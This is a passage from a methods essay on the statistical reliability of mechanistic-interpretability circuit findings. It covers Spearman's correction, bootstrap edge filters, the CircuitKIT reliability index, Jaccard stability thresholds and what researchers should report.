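Researchers sometimes want to know whether two sets of scores agree, such as whether the heads that matter for one task also matter for another. Noise in either set lowers the correlation between them. Spearman's correction adjusts for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the heads' effects on two tasks correlate at 0.60 and both sets have a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.80.

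The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. A researcher who used the split-half figure of 0.998 from a single template would leave the correlation at 0.60, and one who underestimated both reliabilities at 0.50 would get an impossible correlation of 1.2. The correction also widens the interval. With 144 heads, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.70, which becomes 0.65 to 0.93 after correction, even if we treat the reliabilities as known exactly.

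Shared errors are the most serious problem for Spearman's correction, which assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. In the school data, the variances that Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues report imply that the districts' average scores before and after the programme correlated at about 0.56, with reliabilities of 0.24 and 0.32. Spearman's correction raises this to 2.0, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The errors had a correlation of 0.61 because the same students and teachers were involved both times. An analysis that estimated the shared error separately put the true correlation at 0.43, so the observed correlation should have been corrected downwards.

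Patching scores for two tasks often share names, templates or replacement activations, so the same could happen to them. Reporting the uncorrected correlation first is safer. A corrected value can go beside it if the two tasks used independently written prompts, or if the analysis estimated the shared error.

### What researchers have tried on circuits

Nikankin and colleagues used the bootstrap to decide which edges to keep because they had noticed that edge scores could change sign from sample to sample. The sign matters because an edge with a negative score works against the right answer. Excluding edges with practically no effect, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small changed sign across ten samples on indirect object identification, as did 6.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions.

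They drew ten bootstrap samples, each as large as the original dataset, and scored every edge on each one with EAP-IG. For each edge they then calculated

$$\text{mean} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\text{SD of the ten scores}}{\sqrt{10}}$$

and kept the edge only if this interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold.

This filter is weaker than it looks because it divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores by the square root of 10. That standard deviation is already an estimate of the standard error. Dividing it gives the precision of the bootstrap average, which improves with more resampling of the same prompts. The resulting interval is about a third as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. With a threshold of zero, more than half of the edges with no true effect would pass.

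On validation data, the filter alone increased the area under the faithfulness curve for all six model-task pairs, but a larger area can mean that a circuit exaggerates the model's preference. On a measure of how closely circuits match the full model, where lower is better, the filter improved two pairs and worsened four. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on indirect objects, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.28. Perhaps the filter removed so many edges that even the largest circuits could no longer reproduce the model. Edges with a consistent sign are easier to interpret, but a circuit also needs the many small edges whose signs are hard to establish individually.

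*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that runs several circuit-finding methods and reports a set of checks on the result. One check, useful before any search begins, grades a dataset on criteria such as whether the model usually answers correctly and whether the logit difference is large enough to work with.

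CircuitKIT also defines a reliability index for interventions, such as removing the parts of a model that a circuit leaves out. It combines three numbers from repeated searches:

- $R_1$ is the average rank correlation between the components' scores, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.
- $R_2$ is the average size of the intervention's effect, also on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $R_3$ is 1 minus the coefficient of variation of that effect, with negative values set to 0.

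$$\text{index} = \frac{3}{1/R_1 + 1/R_2 + 1/R_3}$$

Seth and colleagues haven't yet measured the index on real circuits. It isn't a reliability coefficient in the psychometric sense, since a perfectly consistent intervention with a small effect ($R_1 = R_3 = 1$, $R_2 = 0.1$) scores only 0.25. The rescaling also inflates $R_1$, which would be 0.5 even if repeated searches ranked the components in completely unrelated orders. With 0.9 for the other two parts, the index would then be 0.71. The three parts are more informative separately.

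They did measure how much circuits overlapped between resampled datasets. Using EAP-IG on six models and two tasks, they found average Jaccard indices between 0.80 and 0.92, far higher than Méloux and colleagues had found with a similar method. But each circuit kept 70% of the model's heads and MLP layers, so most of each circuit's components had to appear in the other. Two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.54, so the overlap was still greater than chance. Each average also comes from only three resamples.

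### Is a Jaccard index above 0.8 good enough?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. In their own bootstrap results, the GPT-2 small circuit for subject-verb agreement, which usually has a single edge, is the only one of eight model-task combinations to pass. The other seven range from 0.33 to 0.69.

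A fixed threshold on the Jaccard index allows more edges to differ in larger circuits. If two circuits each have $k$ edges, $m$ of which are missing from the other, the index is $(k-m)/(k+m)$, so it exceeds 0.8 only when fewer than one in nine of each circuit's edges differ.

| Edges in each circuit | Index if one edge differs | Most edges that can differ with the index above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0 |
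| 10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 111 |

If two candidates are equally likely to take the last place in a five-edge circuit, about half of the pairs of circuits will score 1 and the other half 0.67, so the mean is 0.83 and the circuit passes. With three equally likely candidates, the mean is 0.78 and it fails. In a 1,000-edge circuit, 111 edges can be replaced and the circuit will still barely pass.

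Very large circuits can pass by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a share $f$ of the model's edges have an expected index of about $f/(2-f)$. This is 0.005 when $f$ is 1%, 0.33 when $f$ is 50%, and above 0.8 when $f$ exceeds 89%. The index is therefore hard to interpret without the circuit's size and the chance value.

The index also counts every edge equally, which Méloux and colleagues acknowledge could hide a stable core. In the earlier invented model, two 20-edge circuits shared their ten strong edges and none of their weak ones, for an index of 0.33. Weighting each edge by its score would raise the index to about 0.92, because the ten strong edges account for nearly all of the total score. Each edge's frequency is also informative. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the edge from MLP layer 10 to the output appeared in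 92% of 330 circuits, while the fiftieth most common edge appeared in 49%.

Running 100 resamples can take little extra compute for gradient-based methods. These methods score each prompt separately before averaging, so a researcher who saves those scores can resample them without running the model again. For GPT-2 small, the scores for 1,000 prompts would take up about 130 megabytes.

A circuit that passes the threshold may still fail on new templates, because an ordinary bootstrap only resamples the existing prompts. Resampling whole templates addresses this. Two circuits can also miss the threshold and still work the same way, since different edges can do the same job. Swapping the circuits between datasets shows whether each works on the other's data.

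### A coefficient can't cover what never varied

Zhu warns against reading too much into any of these coefficients. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu calculated a standard reliability coefficient of 0.522 from its verdicts. The same coefficient was 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contained no errors.

The coefficient of 0.522 mostly reflected how much the answers differed in quality. A perfect judge would have received the same value, so it shouldn't be read as the judge's reliability. With only one judge and one set of instructions, the data contained no variation specific to the judge that a formula could have isolated.

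The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. If these errors had been scattered at random, the coefficient would have dropped to about 0.47. But they tended to cluster in the same answers, which made them look like real differences between answers and brought the coefficient back up.

If a patching study uses one template, one counterfactual and one trained model, its reliability can be 0.998 and still give no information about other templates, counterfactuals or training runs.

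Zhu's remedy is to calculate the coefficient on the correct answers too. For circuits, the correct answers are rarely known, so researchers can usually only vary the condition in question or state that the result is limited to it.

### What to report, from cheapest to most expensive

1. The number of templates, the number of prompts in each, the counterfactual, and the circuit's size. These cost nothing, and neither does reporting the change in both answers' logits.
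2. A standard error for each effect and a split-half reliability for the ranking, both calculated by template from saved scores.
3. How often each edge appears when whole templates are resampled, with the mean Jaccard index and its chance value.
4. The circuit's performance on templates that played no part in choosing it, with the unnormalised gap and an interval beside any ratio.
5. Exact patching effects for components near the cut-off, if the original scores were gradient estimates.
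6. Variance components from about ten templates, if the claim is about a task and not one sentence pattern.
7. A repeat of the whole search with another counterfactual, other settings or a retrained model, for claims that reach that far.
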